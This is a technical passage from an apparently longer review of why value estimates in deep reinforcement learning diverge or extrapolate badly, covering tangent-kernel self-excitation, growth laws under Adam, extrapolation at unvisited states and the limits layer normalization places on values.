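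The absolute size of the features doesn't affect the values, since doubling both features just halves w. Runaway values come from a next feature that is longer than the recorded one, combined with a lack of data on the next state. Suppose f' is 1.2 and the dataset gains a second transition, from the next state back to the visited one, also with reward r. Both transitions now update the same weight, and training settles at w ≈ 7.9r. The two values are 7.9r and 9.4r, which are a little low because one feature can't fit both states, but they no longer grow.

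### From one transition to a dataset

Yue and colleagues extended this feedback, which they named self-excitation, to any number of transitions. Let X be the recorded pairs and X* the pairs whose values enter the targets, each consisting of a next state and the action with the highest estimate there. Let u be the list of TD errors, which here means estimate minus target:

u = Q(X) − (r + gamma Q(X*)).

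A small step of gradient descent treats the targets as fixed and corrects the estimates at X in proportion to u. By the tangent kernel formula, those estimates change by −η K(X,X) u, where η is the learning rate. The same step changes the estimates at X* by −η K(X*,X) u, and the targets move by gamma times that amount. Subtracting the movement of the targets from the movement of the estimates gives

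new u = (I + η A) u, where A = gamma K(X*,X) − K(X,X)

and I is the identity matrix.

In the one-transition example, A is the number 0.9 f' − 1, which is −0.1 for f' = 1, −0.055 for f' = 1.05 and +0.08 for f' = 1.2. For a larger dataset, A is a matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of error that a training step rescales without changing its shape, and the pattern grows if its eigenvalue has a positive real part. Yue and colleagues prove that once the policy and the direction of the kernel have settled, the TD errors diverge exactly when A has such an eigenvalue.

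In 2023 they checked this on robot datasets with three-layer networks. Because gamma multiplies the first term of A, a larger gamma should make runaway values more likely, and it did. The runs with a positive largest eigenvalue were the ones whose values eventually passed a million. Within a run, the values stayed level until the eigenvalue rose to a large positive number. They computed the eigenvalue from a normalized kernel, so its rise was not just a side effect of larger weights. But it rose at the same time as the values, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for using the eigenvalue as an early warning.

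ReLU networks easily produce large entries in K(X*,X) because the kernel grows with distance from the origin. In a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units, Yue and colleagues found that a change in the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. If (4, 4) were the next state-action pair, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the target would move 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 times as far as the estimate. The policy makes such pairs more likely because the actions it chooses tend to drift to the edge of the allowed range.

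Achiam and colleagues asked when Q-learning is certain to be stable. Their condition requires the kernel values between different pairs to be tiny. If all pairs are equally common and gamma is 0.99, a pair's kernel values with all the others can add up to at most 0.5% of its value with itself. They call this condition extremely restrictive, and it can't explain why Q-learning often works. But it led them to an experiment in 2019, in which they used the kernel to cancel the effect that the pairs in each training batch have on one another. The resulting algorithm trained stably on simulated robots without a target network. This intervention is evidence that the kernel contributes to instability, although the algorithm did not correct for pairs outside the batch.

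### Loops that the dot product misses

The eigenvalues of A add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. For linear features, the trace is

gamma × sum of phi(s,a) · phi(s',a') − sum of |phi(s,a)|².

By Proposition 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues, linear TD learning therefore does not converge if the trace is at least zero. If the trace is positive, at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, so the criterion of Yue and colleagues also predicts divergence.

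Values can also run away without feature co-adaptation. Suppose two recorded pairs have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their next pairs have the features (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0), respectively. The dot product of each recorded pair's features with those of its next pair is zero, so there is no co-adaptation to penalize. Yet with gamma at 0.9, A has −1 in both diagonal entries and 1.35 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are −2.35 and +0.35, and the positive one makes the values run away. This happens because training on each transition raises the target of the other.

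The DR3 penalty is the sum of these dot products, so it would be zero throughout this loop's first step and would not stop it. This may be another reason DR3 did not help Diff-QL, though this is an inference from the formula.

The trace also connects the two accounts of why dot products grow. If we consider only the output weights, the simplified regularizer R from Theorem 3.1 is minus the trace of A. The drift that lowers R therefore raises the trace, and once an eigenvalue turns positive, self-excitation can drive the growth even without noise. The late divergence on Seaquest fits this sequence, but a direct test would require tracking the eigenvalues throughout the run.

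### How fast the values grow

When features are fixed, self-excitation makes the TD error grow exponentially. In the one-transition example with f' = 1.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error grows by 0.8% per step and doubles about every 87 steps.

Value growth accelerates in a deep network because the kernel grows along with the values. Multiplying every parameter of an L-layer ReLU network without biases by p multiplies the output by p^L, since each layer contributes one factor of p. Each gradient grows by a factor of p^(L−1), so the kernel, a product of two gradients, grows by p^(2L−2). In a two-layer network, both the value and the kernel therefore grow by p². The value's growth rate is proportional to the value times the kernel, and so to the square of the value. With this growth rate, the value reaches infinity in a finite time, and its inverse falls linearly to zero.

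Yue and colleagues used that line to predict a crash. They trained a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and fitted the inverse size of the error between steps 450 and 500:

1/|u| ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144 t.

The line reaches zero at about step 605. When training continued to that step, the network's values and parameters stopped being valid numbers. The line also shows how late the explosion becomes obvious. After step 500, the error takes about 52 steps to double, then 26, then 13. In a three-layer network, the inverse value must be raised to the power 4/3 to give a straight line, and a second run confirmed this too.

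Most value networks train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of its average recent squared gradient. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, the division cancels their size, and every parameter moves by about the learning rate η at each step. The weight norm of a network with P parameters then grows by about η√P per step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 100,000 parameters, that is about 0.095 per step, however large the TD errors have become.

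The weight norm thus grows in proportion to time t, and the value of a network with L layers grows as t^L. With three layers, doubling t multiplies the value by eight. Yue and colleagues found linear growth in the weight norm and cubic growth in the values in their runs with Adam. In their proof, they assume that the gradient has already aligned with the parameters and check that linear growth is consistent with Adam's update rule, so the proof does not rule out other behaviour before this alignment.

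Under the same scaling, the feature norm should grow as t^(L−1), because the features come out of the first L − 1 layers. In a three-layer network trained with Adam, the weight norm would grow as t, the feature norm as t² and the value as t³. This prediction is an inference from the scaling argument, and it applies only during runaway growth, when all layers grow together. In a healthy run, the weight and feature norms need not be linked this way.

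### What the laws assume

The growth laws describe a network in a steady state, where the best action at each next state has stopped changing and the kernel may grow but keeps its direction. Yue and colleagues observed both conditions in their offline runs. They explain that the steady state persists because each update raises the value of the chosen action more than that of any other, so it remains the chosen action. They expect the steady-state assumption to fail when an agent collects new data, because new transitions disturb the kernel's direction.

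Their analysis also leaves out the slowly refreshed target network. The one-transition example suggests that a slow target delays the runaway but doesn't prevent it. With f' = 1.2, if training fits each frozen target completely before the next refresh, every refresh multiplies the TD error by 1.08. The error then doubles in nine refreshes, or 9,000 steps at one refresh per 1,000 steps. The delay can matter because an agent that collects data may correct the false value in the meantime. In online tests by Yue and colleagues, the standard algorithm SAC learned to control two simulated walking robots with a slow target, but its scores stayed near zero without one.

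The third assumption is a very small learning rate. With a larger one, values can explode even if all of A's eigenvalues are negative, because each correction overshoots. Here the absolute length of the features does matter. If both features in the one-transition example have length c, each step multiplies the TD error by 1 − 0.1ηc². With a learning rate of 0.1, the error grows once c exceeds about 14. The estimates then jump back and forth across the correct value at every step, whereas self-excitation pushes them steadily in one direction.

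Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025), in *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, measured this kind of instability with fixed features. They estimated values on an 11-state random walk, using data from the policy they were evaluating. Linear TD learning converges in that case if the step size shrinks suitably. With an initial step size of 10, the estimates were close to the true values. With 30, they were far off, and their spread over 100 runs was several orders of magnitude wider. Tripling the step size has the same effect on the values as making every feature vector √3 (about 1.7) times as long.

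Kim and colleagues propose replacing the step size α with α / (1 + α|phi|²), so that no update can move an estimate by more than its TD error. With α = 1, a feature vector of length 1 gets a step size of 0.5, and one of length 10 gets about 0.01. This stops overshooting but not self-excitation, because the update still points in the same direction. With f' = 1.2, a smaller step still widens the gap between estimate and target, but more slowly.

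### Many updates on little data

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) produced runaway values in an agent that can collect its own data. They repeated a 2022 test by Nikishin and colleagues, using a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. The SAC agent first collected 1,000 samples with random actions. It then trained on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data, a phase they call priming, before returning to normal training.

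The values began at a reasonable level during priming and later diverged, even for recorded state-action pairs. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and gamma is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100. Agents that had received more updates reached higher values and took longer to start learning afterwards. Hussing and colleagues found that many of these agents recover once new data have corrected the inflated values, whereas Nikishin and colleagues had concluded that such agents lose the ability to learn altogether. In other runs, the values fell suddenly from very high to very low, the features lost many of their independent directions, and some agents never recovered.

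Adam's second moment, its running average of squared gradients, rose together with the values. Hussing and colleagues suspect that Adam's memory of past gradients drives the values up further. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, since larger values produce larger errors and thus larger gradients, whatever started the growth. Stronger evidence is that an agent using stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam performed well after 100,000 priming updates. In the theory of Yue and colleagues, the criterion for divergence is the same for both optimizers. But it applies only once the network has settled, so Adam may matter by bringing the network to an unstable state sooner, though this explanation is untested.

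Unfamiliar actions contribute to the divergence. When Hussing and colleagues added a term that kept the policy close to the recorded actions during priming, the values diverged much less, though they still diverged. Weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training) also helped only in part. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard defence against overestimation, was not enough to stop the divergence either. Self-excitation would explain that, because both critics can have longer feature vectors at the next state-action pair, and then both critics' estimates grow.

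The offline results show the same limit on policy constraints. In 2023 Yue and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint in Diff-QL on a large AntMaze task. With a weak constraint, the agent reached a decent score before its values diverged and the score fell to zero. With a constraint 20 times as strong, the values did not diverge, but the policy copied the flawed recordings too closely to leave the maze. When they kept only 1% of the transitions from datasets of walking robots, values diverged with every method they tried, including methods that constrain the policy or lower the value estimates. In a sample this sparse, most next states never receive their own update.

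Divergence also occurs without priming. When five agents learned to make a simulated humanoid run, with 32 updates per step of experience, their values diverged at unpredictable times and their critics' losses grew along with the values. Hussing and colleagues conclude that overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because agents that had overfitted their early data would have predicted those data well, and these didn't. Theorem 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues requires near-zero TD error, which the large losses also rule out, at least for this stage.

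### Early growth in larger critics

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tracked the growth over a much larger set of online runs. They trained 612 agents on five simulated robots, using critics with no normalization and 2,048 units per layer, eight times the usual width. They stopped a run when its critic loss passed 100 million or the average size of its values passed a million.

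With four updates per step of experience, 31 of 64 runs on the two-legged Walker2d reached that point within 80,000 steps, as did 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant. Runs with the same settings differed only in their random seed, but the growth of their values between steps 5,000 and 15,000 largely predicted which would fail first. In a pair of runs, the one whose values grew faster failed sooner 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% of the time on Ant, compared with 50% by chance. At step 15,000, the values of a typical failing run still had to grow more than a hundredfold before it failed.

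The growth was slower than exponential. In all 72 failing runs that Bu and colleagues fitted, the curve bent downwards on a logarithmic scale, and on Walker2d a straight line extended from its early part predicted failure a median of 32,000 steps too soon. Power-law growth also bends downwards on this scale, so the result agrees with the law for Adam, but the bend doesn't identify the exponent. The result is also the first sign that the law's general shape may hold for agents that collect data, a case Yue and colleagues had excluded.

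At 16 updates per step on Walker2d, all 10 wide critics failed within 30,000 steps. Critics of the usual width, trained with smaller batches, had no failures in 24 runs of 40,000 steps. Under the law for Adam, the weight norm grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the norms of wider layers should grow faster. But Bu and colleagues changed the batch size along with the width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

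Their runs also show that features can be damaged without values running away. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, more than three quarters of the critic's units became nearly inactive, yet values stayed around 100 and the agent kept improving for 60,000 steps. On Walker2d and Ant, the share of inactive units predicted failure no better than chance. The drop in effective rank after learning began predicted failure better, about as well as the growth in values did, and the drop and the growth started at about the same time.

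A run can be unsound without ever triggering the stopping rule. One HalfCheetah agent continued to 200,000 steps, by which time its values had passed 1,000 and its score had fallen to less than half its best. On Walker2d, values were still rising in 30 of the 33 runs that reached 80,000 steps. With another algorithm, TD3, the early signal predicted failure no better than chance.

### Norm growth without runaway values

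Weights can grow a great deal in a healthy run. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the weight norms of two agents on a simplified version of the game Breakout: an ordinary DQN and SCORER, which treats feature learning and value learning as a game between a leader and a follower. Both norms grew, then levelled off in the second half of training. SCORER's grew faster and ended higher, yet SCORER also played better. At least on this game, weight norm alone is therefore not a reliable sign that training is going wrong.

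*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee et al., 2025) measured feature, weight and gradient norms separately. It compared Simba, a critic with layer normalization and weight decay, with its successor SimbaV2, which keeps features and most weights at a fixed norm. On difficult humanoid and dog-like robots, all three of Simba's norms fluctuated widely and often drifted apart between the encoder, which produces the features, and the predictor, which turns them into values. Simba still learned well, averaging a score of 0.78 over 57 tasks, compared with 0.89 for SimbaV2.

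Lee and colleagues averaged the feature norms over layers and did not separate them by state-action pair, so their measurements can't show whether features were longer at next pairs than at recorded ones. In the one-transition example, the ratio of these two lengths determines whether the value stays stable or runs away.

They did find that norm growth causes another problem by changing the effective learning rate, which they define as the gradient norm divided by the weight norm. In Simba, this rate rose over time in the critic's encoder and fell in its predictor, so the two parts no longer learned at the same speed. Simba's scores stopped improving beyond one or two updates per step of experience unless they periodically reset its weights, whereas SimbaV2's scores kept improving up to eight. SimbaV2 also changes the loss and rescales the rewards, but a version with only those two changes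 did not benefit from more updates, which suggests that the fixed norms explain the improvement.

With plain gradient descent, weight growth would lower the effective learning rate of a normalized layer and raise that of an unnormalized network. If normalization follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradient by 10, so the ratio of gradient size to weight size falls to a hundredth of its previous value. In a plain three-layer ReLU network, multiplying all weights by 10 multiplies the gradient of Q by 100, so the ratio rises tenfold for the same TD error.

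Adam weakens this contrast because its step size hardly depends on the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.03 can change by about 1% per step and a weight of 0.3 by about 0.1%, with or without normalization. If a critic's weights have grown tenfold, the same relative change therefore takes roughly ten times as many updates, including when the change is needed to correct a false value.

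## What decides whether an unvisited state is rated too high or too low, and by how much?

A network overrates a state when its estimate exceeds the true value. The way ReLU networks extrapolate determines the estimate but not the truth, so the same prediction can be too high in one task and too low in another. The tangent kernel formula shows this in the simplest case, a very wide network that starts with an output of zero and trains on a single recorded pair x1 with the target y. Its prediction at any other pair x is

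f(x) = y × K(x,x1) / K(x1,x1).

### One recorded target

For a network with one hidden layer and no added constants, this kernel ratio depends only on the angle between the two input vectors and on how many times longer x is than x1. With a target of 10, the formula gives these predictions:

| Angle between x and x1 | x as long as x1 | Twice as long | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 20 | 50 |
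| 60° | 4.7 | 9.4 | 23.6 |
| 90° | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between about 113° and 180° the predictions are slightly negative. Everywhere else a positive target gives a positive prediction that grows with distance.

Suppose every pair has a true value of 10, as it would if each step gave a reward of 1 and gamma were 0.9. The network's prediction is then 40 too high for the pair five times as long in the same direction, and 8.4 too low for the pair of equal length at a right angle. If each step gives a reward of -1 instead, the target, the true values and the predictions all change sign, so the first prediction is 40 too low and the second is 8.4 too high. In this example, the sign of the error depends on the sign of the target and on whether the kernel ratio is above or below 1.

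### The trend at the edge

With several recorded pairs, the prediction is a weighted sum of their targets, and some of the weights can be negative. Suppose the input is a single number, the network also has added constants, and the data lie at 1 and 2. At 5, the formula for a very wide network with one hidden layer (and constants as strong as one extra input fixed at 1) gives

f(5) = 2.87 × (target at 2) − 1.34 × (target at 1).

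Targets of 10 at state 1 and 4 at state 2 give a prediction of −1.9 at state 5, so a steep decline at the edge of the data leads to a low prediction beyond it. But targets of 10 and 9 give 12.4, although a straight line through them would fall to 6. The prediction is a weighted sum of the two targets, and the weights add up to 1.53, so two equal targets of 10 give 15.3. The prediction at state 5 is lower than the value at state 2 only if the target drops by more than about 28% from state 1 to state 2.

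Ordinary networks seem to follow the slope at the edge of the data more closely than in the kernel calculation. The networks that Ziomek and colleagues trained continued the local trend, so that slope is probably the better guide in practice. But the kernel calculation is a reason not to rely on it when the decline is slight.

An upward trend can also be correct. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes a regression test in which the target is the distance of a two-number input from the origin. The data stop at a distance of 0.5, but the true value and the network's predictions both keep rising beyond that, so a straight continuation is roughly correct. The paper calls the rise catastrophic overestimation, by the standard that no estimate outside the data should exceed the highest value inside them. This standard is sensible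 for an agent that can't check its estimates, but accurate estimates can violate it.

### Distance times slope

Suppose the estimate is correct at the edge of the data. If the network then continues with slope v while the true value changes by m per unit of distance on average, the error at distance d is

d × (v − m).

In the earlier example of the pushing robot, v was 4 and m was −2. The maximum force was 1.5 past the edge, so the error there was 1.5 × (4 − (−2)) = 9.

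The slope in any direction is at most the length of w times the product of the hidden layers' largest singular values. This is because each weight matrix in the slope formula multiplies a vector's length by at most its largest singular value, and a mask only sets entries to zero, so it can't lengthen a vector. If w has length 1.5 and two hidden layers have largest singular values of 2 and 3, the slope is at most 9. At a distance of 2 from a recorded pair with an estimate of 10, the network's value must then be between −8 and 28. The bound limits how much the value can change but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

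The weight norm gives a far looser upper bound. A layer of 256 by 256 weights with a common random initialization has a weight norm of about 22.6, but it lengthens a vector by a factor of at most about 2.8. The norm is more informative about growth, because the output and slope of a three-layer network grow roughly with the cube of the scale of its parameters. Weights that are 10% larger therefore make the slope about 33% steeper. Yue and colleagues checked this scaling on a network from a run whose values had diverged. Multiplying its parameters by 5 multiplied an output by 124.99, and multiplying them by 10 multiplied it by 999.78. These are close to the 125 and 1,000 that exact cubic scaling would give, even though the network had bias terms.

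That calculation assumes that all layers grow together. Weights can also grow in directions that don't change the slope, and in the Breakout runs described earlier they grew while the agents kept playing well. A rising weight norm raises the upper bound on the slope but doesn't show how close the slope is to that bound.

The kernel shows how much each update adds at a distance. The 4.5-fold effect at (4, 4) described earlier comes from Yue and colleagues' map of the kernel between the point (0.1, 0.2) and points on the surrounding plane. The values were lowest near this reference point and rose towards the edges of the map. The lowest values look close to zero because the map uses a normalized scale, but the raw kernel there is still positive, so an update moves nearby predictions, though less than distant ones. When Yue and colleagues added layer normalization, the kernel instead peaked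 at the reference point and was lower further away.

The effect is probably only 4.5 because the network has biases. The point (4, 4) is about 25 times as far from the origin as the reference point, in nearly the same direction. For an infinitely wide network without biases, the formula gives a factor of about 23. With biases as strong as one extra input fixed at 1, the factor is only about 2.

### The initial value and the sign of the rewards

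The calculations so far assume an initial output of zero. In general, training adds the weighted corrections to the network's initial prediction, so the estimate stays near that prediction where the kernel is weak. If each step gives a reward of −1 and gamma is 0.9, recorded pairs end up near −10, and an unfamiliar pair that stays near 0 is rated above every pair in the data.

Adding 2 to every reward reverses this. The true values rise from −10 to +10, and the unfamiliar pair now looks worse than the recorded ones. In a task without an end, adding b to every reward raises every true value by b / (1 − gamma) and doesn't change which policy is best. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that the shift has the same effect as lowering the network's initial values by that amount. A positive shift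 should therefore make an offline agent more cautious about unfamiliar actions, and a negative one bolder.

The kernel formula shows when this is right. Write B for b / (1 − gamma) and S for the sum of the weights at an unfamiliar pair. The shift raises every recorded target by B, so it raises the prediction by S × B, while the true value rises by B. Compared with the truth, the prediction moves by

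(S − 1) × B.

When B is 20, the estimate for a pair with S = 0.16 falls by 16.8 relative to its true value, and the estimate for a pair with S = 1.53, like the point at 5 in the two-point example, rises by 10.6. A positive shift can therefore worsen overestimation far out along familiar directions. If the network falls back to the mean target, as Kang and colleagues found for many unfamiliar images, S is 1 and the shift makes no difference. The formula treats the targets as fixed, so applying it to TD learning is an inference.

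Sun and colleagues assume that extremely unfamiliar inputs have values near zero. In their appendix they defend only the weaker claim that there are always some extremely unfamiliar inputs with values near zero, which doesn't rule out large values at others. Even so, as they predicted, adding a constant to the rewards improved the results in every one of their 2022 offline tests, and subtracting one made them worse. The tests used datasets of 10,000 steps and two base methods, CQL and BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions resembling the recorded ones. The usual shift was 8 per step, which raises the true values by 800 if gamma is 0.99.

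These scores are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar actions, because Sun and colleagues did not compare the estimates for such actions with true values. The scores in Hopper and Walker2d also have a second explanation. An episode ends when the robot falls, so an extra reward for every step also rewards staying upright.

Their experiments with agents that collect their own data are less open to that objection, because the shift was negative and the aim was exploration. On four small mazes and a task where a car must climb out of a valley, DQN learned better with 0.5 subtracted from every reward. Adding a standard novelty bonus, which is always positive, made DQN worse than having no bonus. The bonus helped when they subtracted a constant from it so that it was never positive. We would expect this if untried actions keep values near zero, because a positive bonus makes the actions the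 agent has already tried look better than the rest.

### The maximum keeps the high errors

Estimates can be too high or too low, but a policy that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose several actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.56 with two actions, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. Bootstrapping then spreads these errors, and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a further feedback loop in which raising the values of actions near an overrated one might also raise the overrated estimate, because networks are smooth.

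Continuous actions are even easier to exploit, because the errors of neighbouring actions are not independent. Where Q is linear in the motor commands, its maximum over the allowed range lies at a corner. Suppose a robot has three motors with commands from −1 to 1, and the slopes of Q are 2, −1 and 0.5. Q is then 3.5 higher at (1, −1, 1) than at the middle of the range, and 3.5 lower at the opposite corner. Reversing all three slopes swaps the two corners, but the maximum is still 3.5 above the middle. The steepness of the slopes therefore matters more than their signs when the policy can choose actions freely.

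*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling* reports how far policies go towards these corners. Critics learned only from recorded actions, using offline SARSA, and a policy then learned to choose the action with the highest estimated value. The lengths below are averages over five runs, given as a share of the greatest possible length.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalization |
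|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pen (a robot hand), cloned | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, small and diverse | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, ultra and diverse | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For Hopper's three motors, commands drawn uniformly at random would have an average length of about 0.55, so the recorded actions are only slightly longer than random ones, while the policy's actions are almost at a corner. Layer normalization barely changes where the maximum lies. It may still lower the estimate there, but we can't tell that from action lengths. We also can't tell from them whether the chosen actions are bad, since full power is sometimes the best choice.

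Yue and colleagues saw a similar drift in 2023, in runs whose values diverged through self-excitation. The offline SARSA tests show that the preference for extreme actions doesn't require this feedback, because the policy's actions never entered the targets.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such actions are bad. Its policy turns random noise into an action in small steps, and the critic's gradient steers each step towards higher values. The paper compares several ways of computing this gradient. The simplest uses the gradient at the half-finished, noisy action, a kind of input the critic never trained on.

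Across 20 simulated tasks, that method produced the highest Q-values, higher even than those found by drawing many actions from the unguided policy and keeping the one with the highest estimate. Its actions were also the farthest from the recorded ones, and the agent performed poorly. The critic had learned only from recorded actions, so searching for high estimates was enough to find actions it overrated.

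Zhou and colleagues also varied the strength of their method's steering, which computes the gradient at an estimate of the finished action. Stronger steering improved scores on most tasks up to a point. Beyond that, it could push actions outside the data and lower scores. Training the critic on half or a quarter of the data lowered scores on some tasks. Giving the policy less data while leaving the critic unchanged made little difference, which suggests that the critic's data coverage mattered more than the policy's.

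### Gaps, edges and expert data

With the same number of recorded steps, a critic can be accurate or inaccurate depending on where those steps lie. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, trained critics on a one-dimensional walk. The position ran from −10 to 10, each move covered at most one unit, and the reward rose from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. They varied the shape of the dataset and mapped the critics' errors over all positions and moves. The errors tended to be small inside or near the convex hull of the recorded position-move pairs.

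Their explanation uses the tangent kernel. If d is the distance from x to the nearest recorded pair and m is the length of the shorter of these two input vectors, then

|Q(x) − Q(nearest recorded pair)| ≤ C × (√(m × d) + 2d)

for some constant C. With m = 4 and C = 1, the limit is 0.22 at a distance of 0.01, 4 at a distance of 1 and 60 at a distance of 25.

Inside the hull, d can't exceed the hull's diameter, but outside it d can grow without limit. The formula is the same in both places, so an input just outside the hull can have a tighter bound than one in the middle of a wide gap inside it. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, use this to extend the region they consider safe to a band around the hull.

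Each paper's bound compares two estimates. It doesn't limit the error, because the true value can change abruptly between the two pairs. Suppose a robot has recordings of passing a pillar on the left and on the right, both worth 10. Walking straight ahead is between the two, so its estimate would probably be near 10, but the robot would hit the pillar.

The hull also depends on which inputs it includes. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling* defines a hull for each state from the actions recorded there. With continuous states, the same state rarely occurs twice, so this hull often contains only one action. Li, Zhan and colleagues avoid this by building one hull from states and actions together.

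Expert data can be especially misleading because they cover such a narrow range of actions. In *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated car that receives a reward of 100 for reaching the middle of a line and is penalized for large movements. Their expert dataset contained actions within 0.05 of the best one, and their medium dataset actions within 0.5. They trained networks directly on the true Q-values of the recorded state-action pairs. Networks trained on the medium data estimated values well over the whole range of actions, but those trained on the expert data gave nearly the same value to every action, even terrible ones.

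Bootstrapping can't have caused this, since the targets were exact. The more likely reason is that values change little near an optimum. Where the value is smooth, the value lost grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best action, so if the recorded actions are spread a tenth as widely, their values differ by about a hundredth as much. A flat extrapolation is still a straight line, and it overrates other actions here because the recorded ones are the best available. If the recorded actions were poor, the same flat line would underrate better ones.

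The kernel showed the same contrast on Hopper and on a cart balancing a double pendulum. After training on expert data, an update at one action moved the values of all other actions about equally, whereas after training on medium data, its effect weakened with distance from that action. An unnormalized network can therefore have patterns other than the growth with distance in the map by Yue and colleagues.

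Kim, Lee and colleagues then let a policy choose the highest-valued actions. For comparison, they trained the Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions that led to a requested return. The mixed data below contain everything a partly trained agent had experienced.

| Robot | Highest value, expert data | Imitation, expert data | Highest value, mixed data | Imitation, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
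| HalfCheetah | −4.1 | 91.4 | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 110.1 | 92.1 | 82.7 |
| Walker2d | −0.2 | 109.2 | 91.2 | 66.6 |

Choosing the action with the highest value failed completely on expert data, but on mixed data it beat imitation for all three robots. Small mistakes can also take a robot into states the expert never visited, so false values at the recorded states may not fully explain the failure.

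### Measurements at unvisited states

Most of this evidence concerns unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Unvisited states differ because a TD target takes a maximum over actions but not over states. The next state comes from the recorded step, whether the network rates that state too high or too low, so errors of both signs can enter the targets. The policy can select among states only when it can influence where the training steps lead.

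Sims and colleagues observed this selection in a small test environment, where the policy acted in short synthetic runs that used the true dynamics. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. Between rounds 25 and 160, the policy began to move toward state-action pairs that it had never observed. After that, it reached the edge-of-reach states, whose values are never updated directly, and the values grew without limit. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward.

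Without such selection, the direction of the error varies. Among the critics described earlier, the Amidar critic overrated the altered states, while the walking robots' critics in the relay experiment gave low values even to states from which the robot could carry on. The driving critic that Duan and colleagues tested barely distinguished new combinations of vehicles from familiar ones, so it overrated the new combinations in which the agent went on to fail. They add that more exploration in the training environment could not have corrected this error, because these combinations never occur there.

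Other work tests remedies and reports how well the agent performs. Li, Zhan and colleagues deleted the data from two small areas on the route through an AntMaze. Three leading methods then failed, even though recorded paths ran close by. We can't tell from a failed run whether the critic rated the missing areas too high or too low. Some methods assume the risk is overestimation. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the values of states around the dataset, and *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* describes a penalty for leaving the region the data cover.

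None of these studies compares the error at an unvisited state with the slope at the edge of the data, the sign of the rewards or the kernel weights. This account of the error's direction and size at unvisited states is therefore an inference from the kernel formula and from experiments on regression and unfamiliar actions.

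## How far does normalizing the features limit the error?

A value can only be large if the feature vector or the output weights are long. Layer normalization limits the length of the feature vector, separately for each input. It subtracts the mean from the n numbers that a layer produces before the ReLU, then divides the results by the standard deviation of those numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The numbers 100, 300, 500 and 700 become the same four numbers. Normalization therefore keeps the pattern of the layer's outputs but removes their overall size.

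### A limit that moves with the output weights

After normalization, the squares of the n numbers average 1, so they add up to n and the vector has length √n. The ReLU then sets the negative numbers to zero, which can only shorten the vector. If this is the last hidden layer, the feature norm is at most √n for every input, and

|Q(s,a)| = |w · phi(s,a)| ≤ |w| × |phi(s,a)| ≤ √n × |w|.

With 256 units and output weights of norm 10, no state or action can get a value above 160 or below −160, however unfamiliar it is.

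The argument comes from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023), which gives the limit as |w|. That would require feature vectors no longer than 1, but in the four-number example the vector has length 2, or 1.41 after the ReLU. *WOMBET* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) repeats the |w| limit, which is 16 times too low at a width of 256. The main conclusion, that for given weights the value can't grow forever as the input moves away from the data, still holds.

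The formula also assumes that the normalization has no learned rescaling. Many implementations multiply each normalized number by a learned factor and add a learned constant. If the largest factor were 2, the limit would double to 320, and the added constants would raise it further. If the normalization sits in an earlier layer, each later layer can multiply the vector's length by up to that layer's largest singular value. One later layer with a largest singular value of 3 would raise the limit from 160 to 480.

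More importantly, training changes the output weights w, so the limit is not fixed. To give any recorded pair a value of 1,000, a critic with 256 units must have output weights of length 62.5 or more, which makes its limit at least 1,000 too. If the values kept growing during training, the limit would rise with them. If layer normalization prevents this growth, it must do so by changing how an update at one pair affects the others.

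### A guarantee that depends on training

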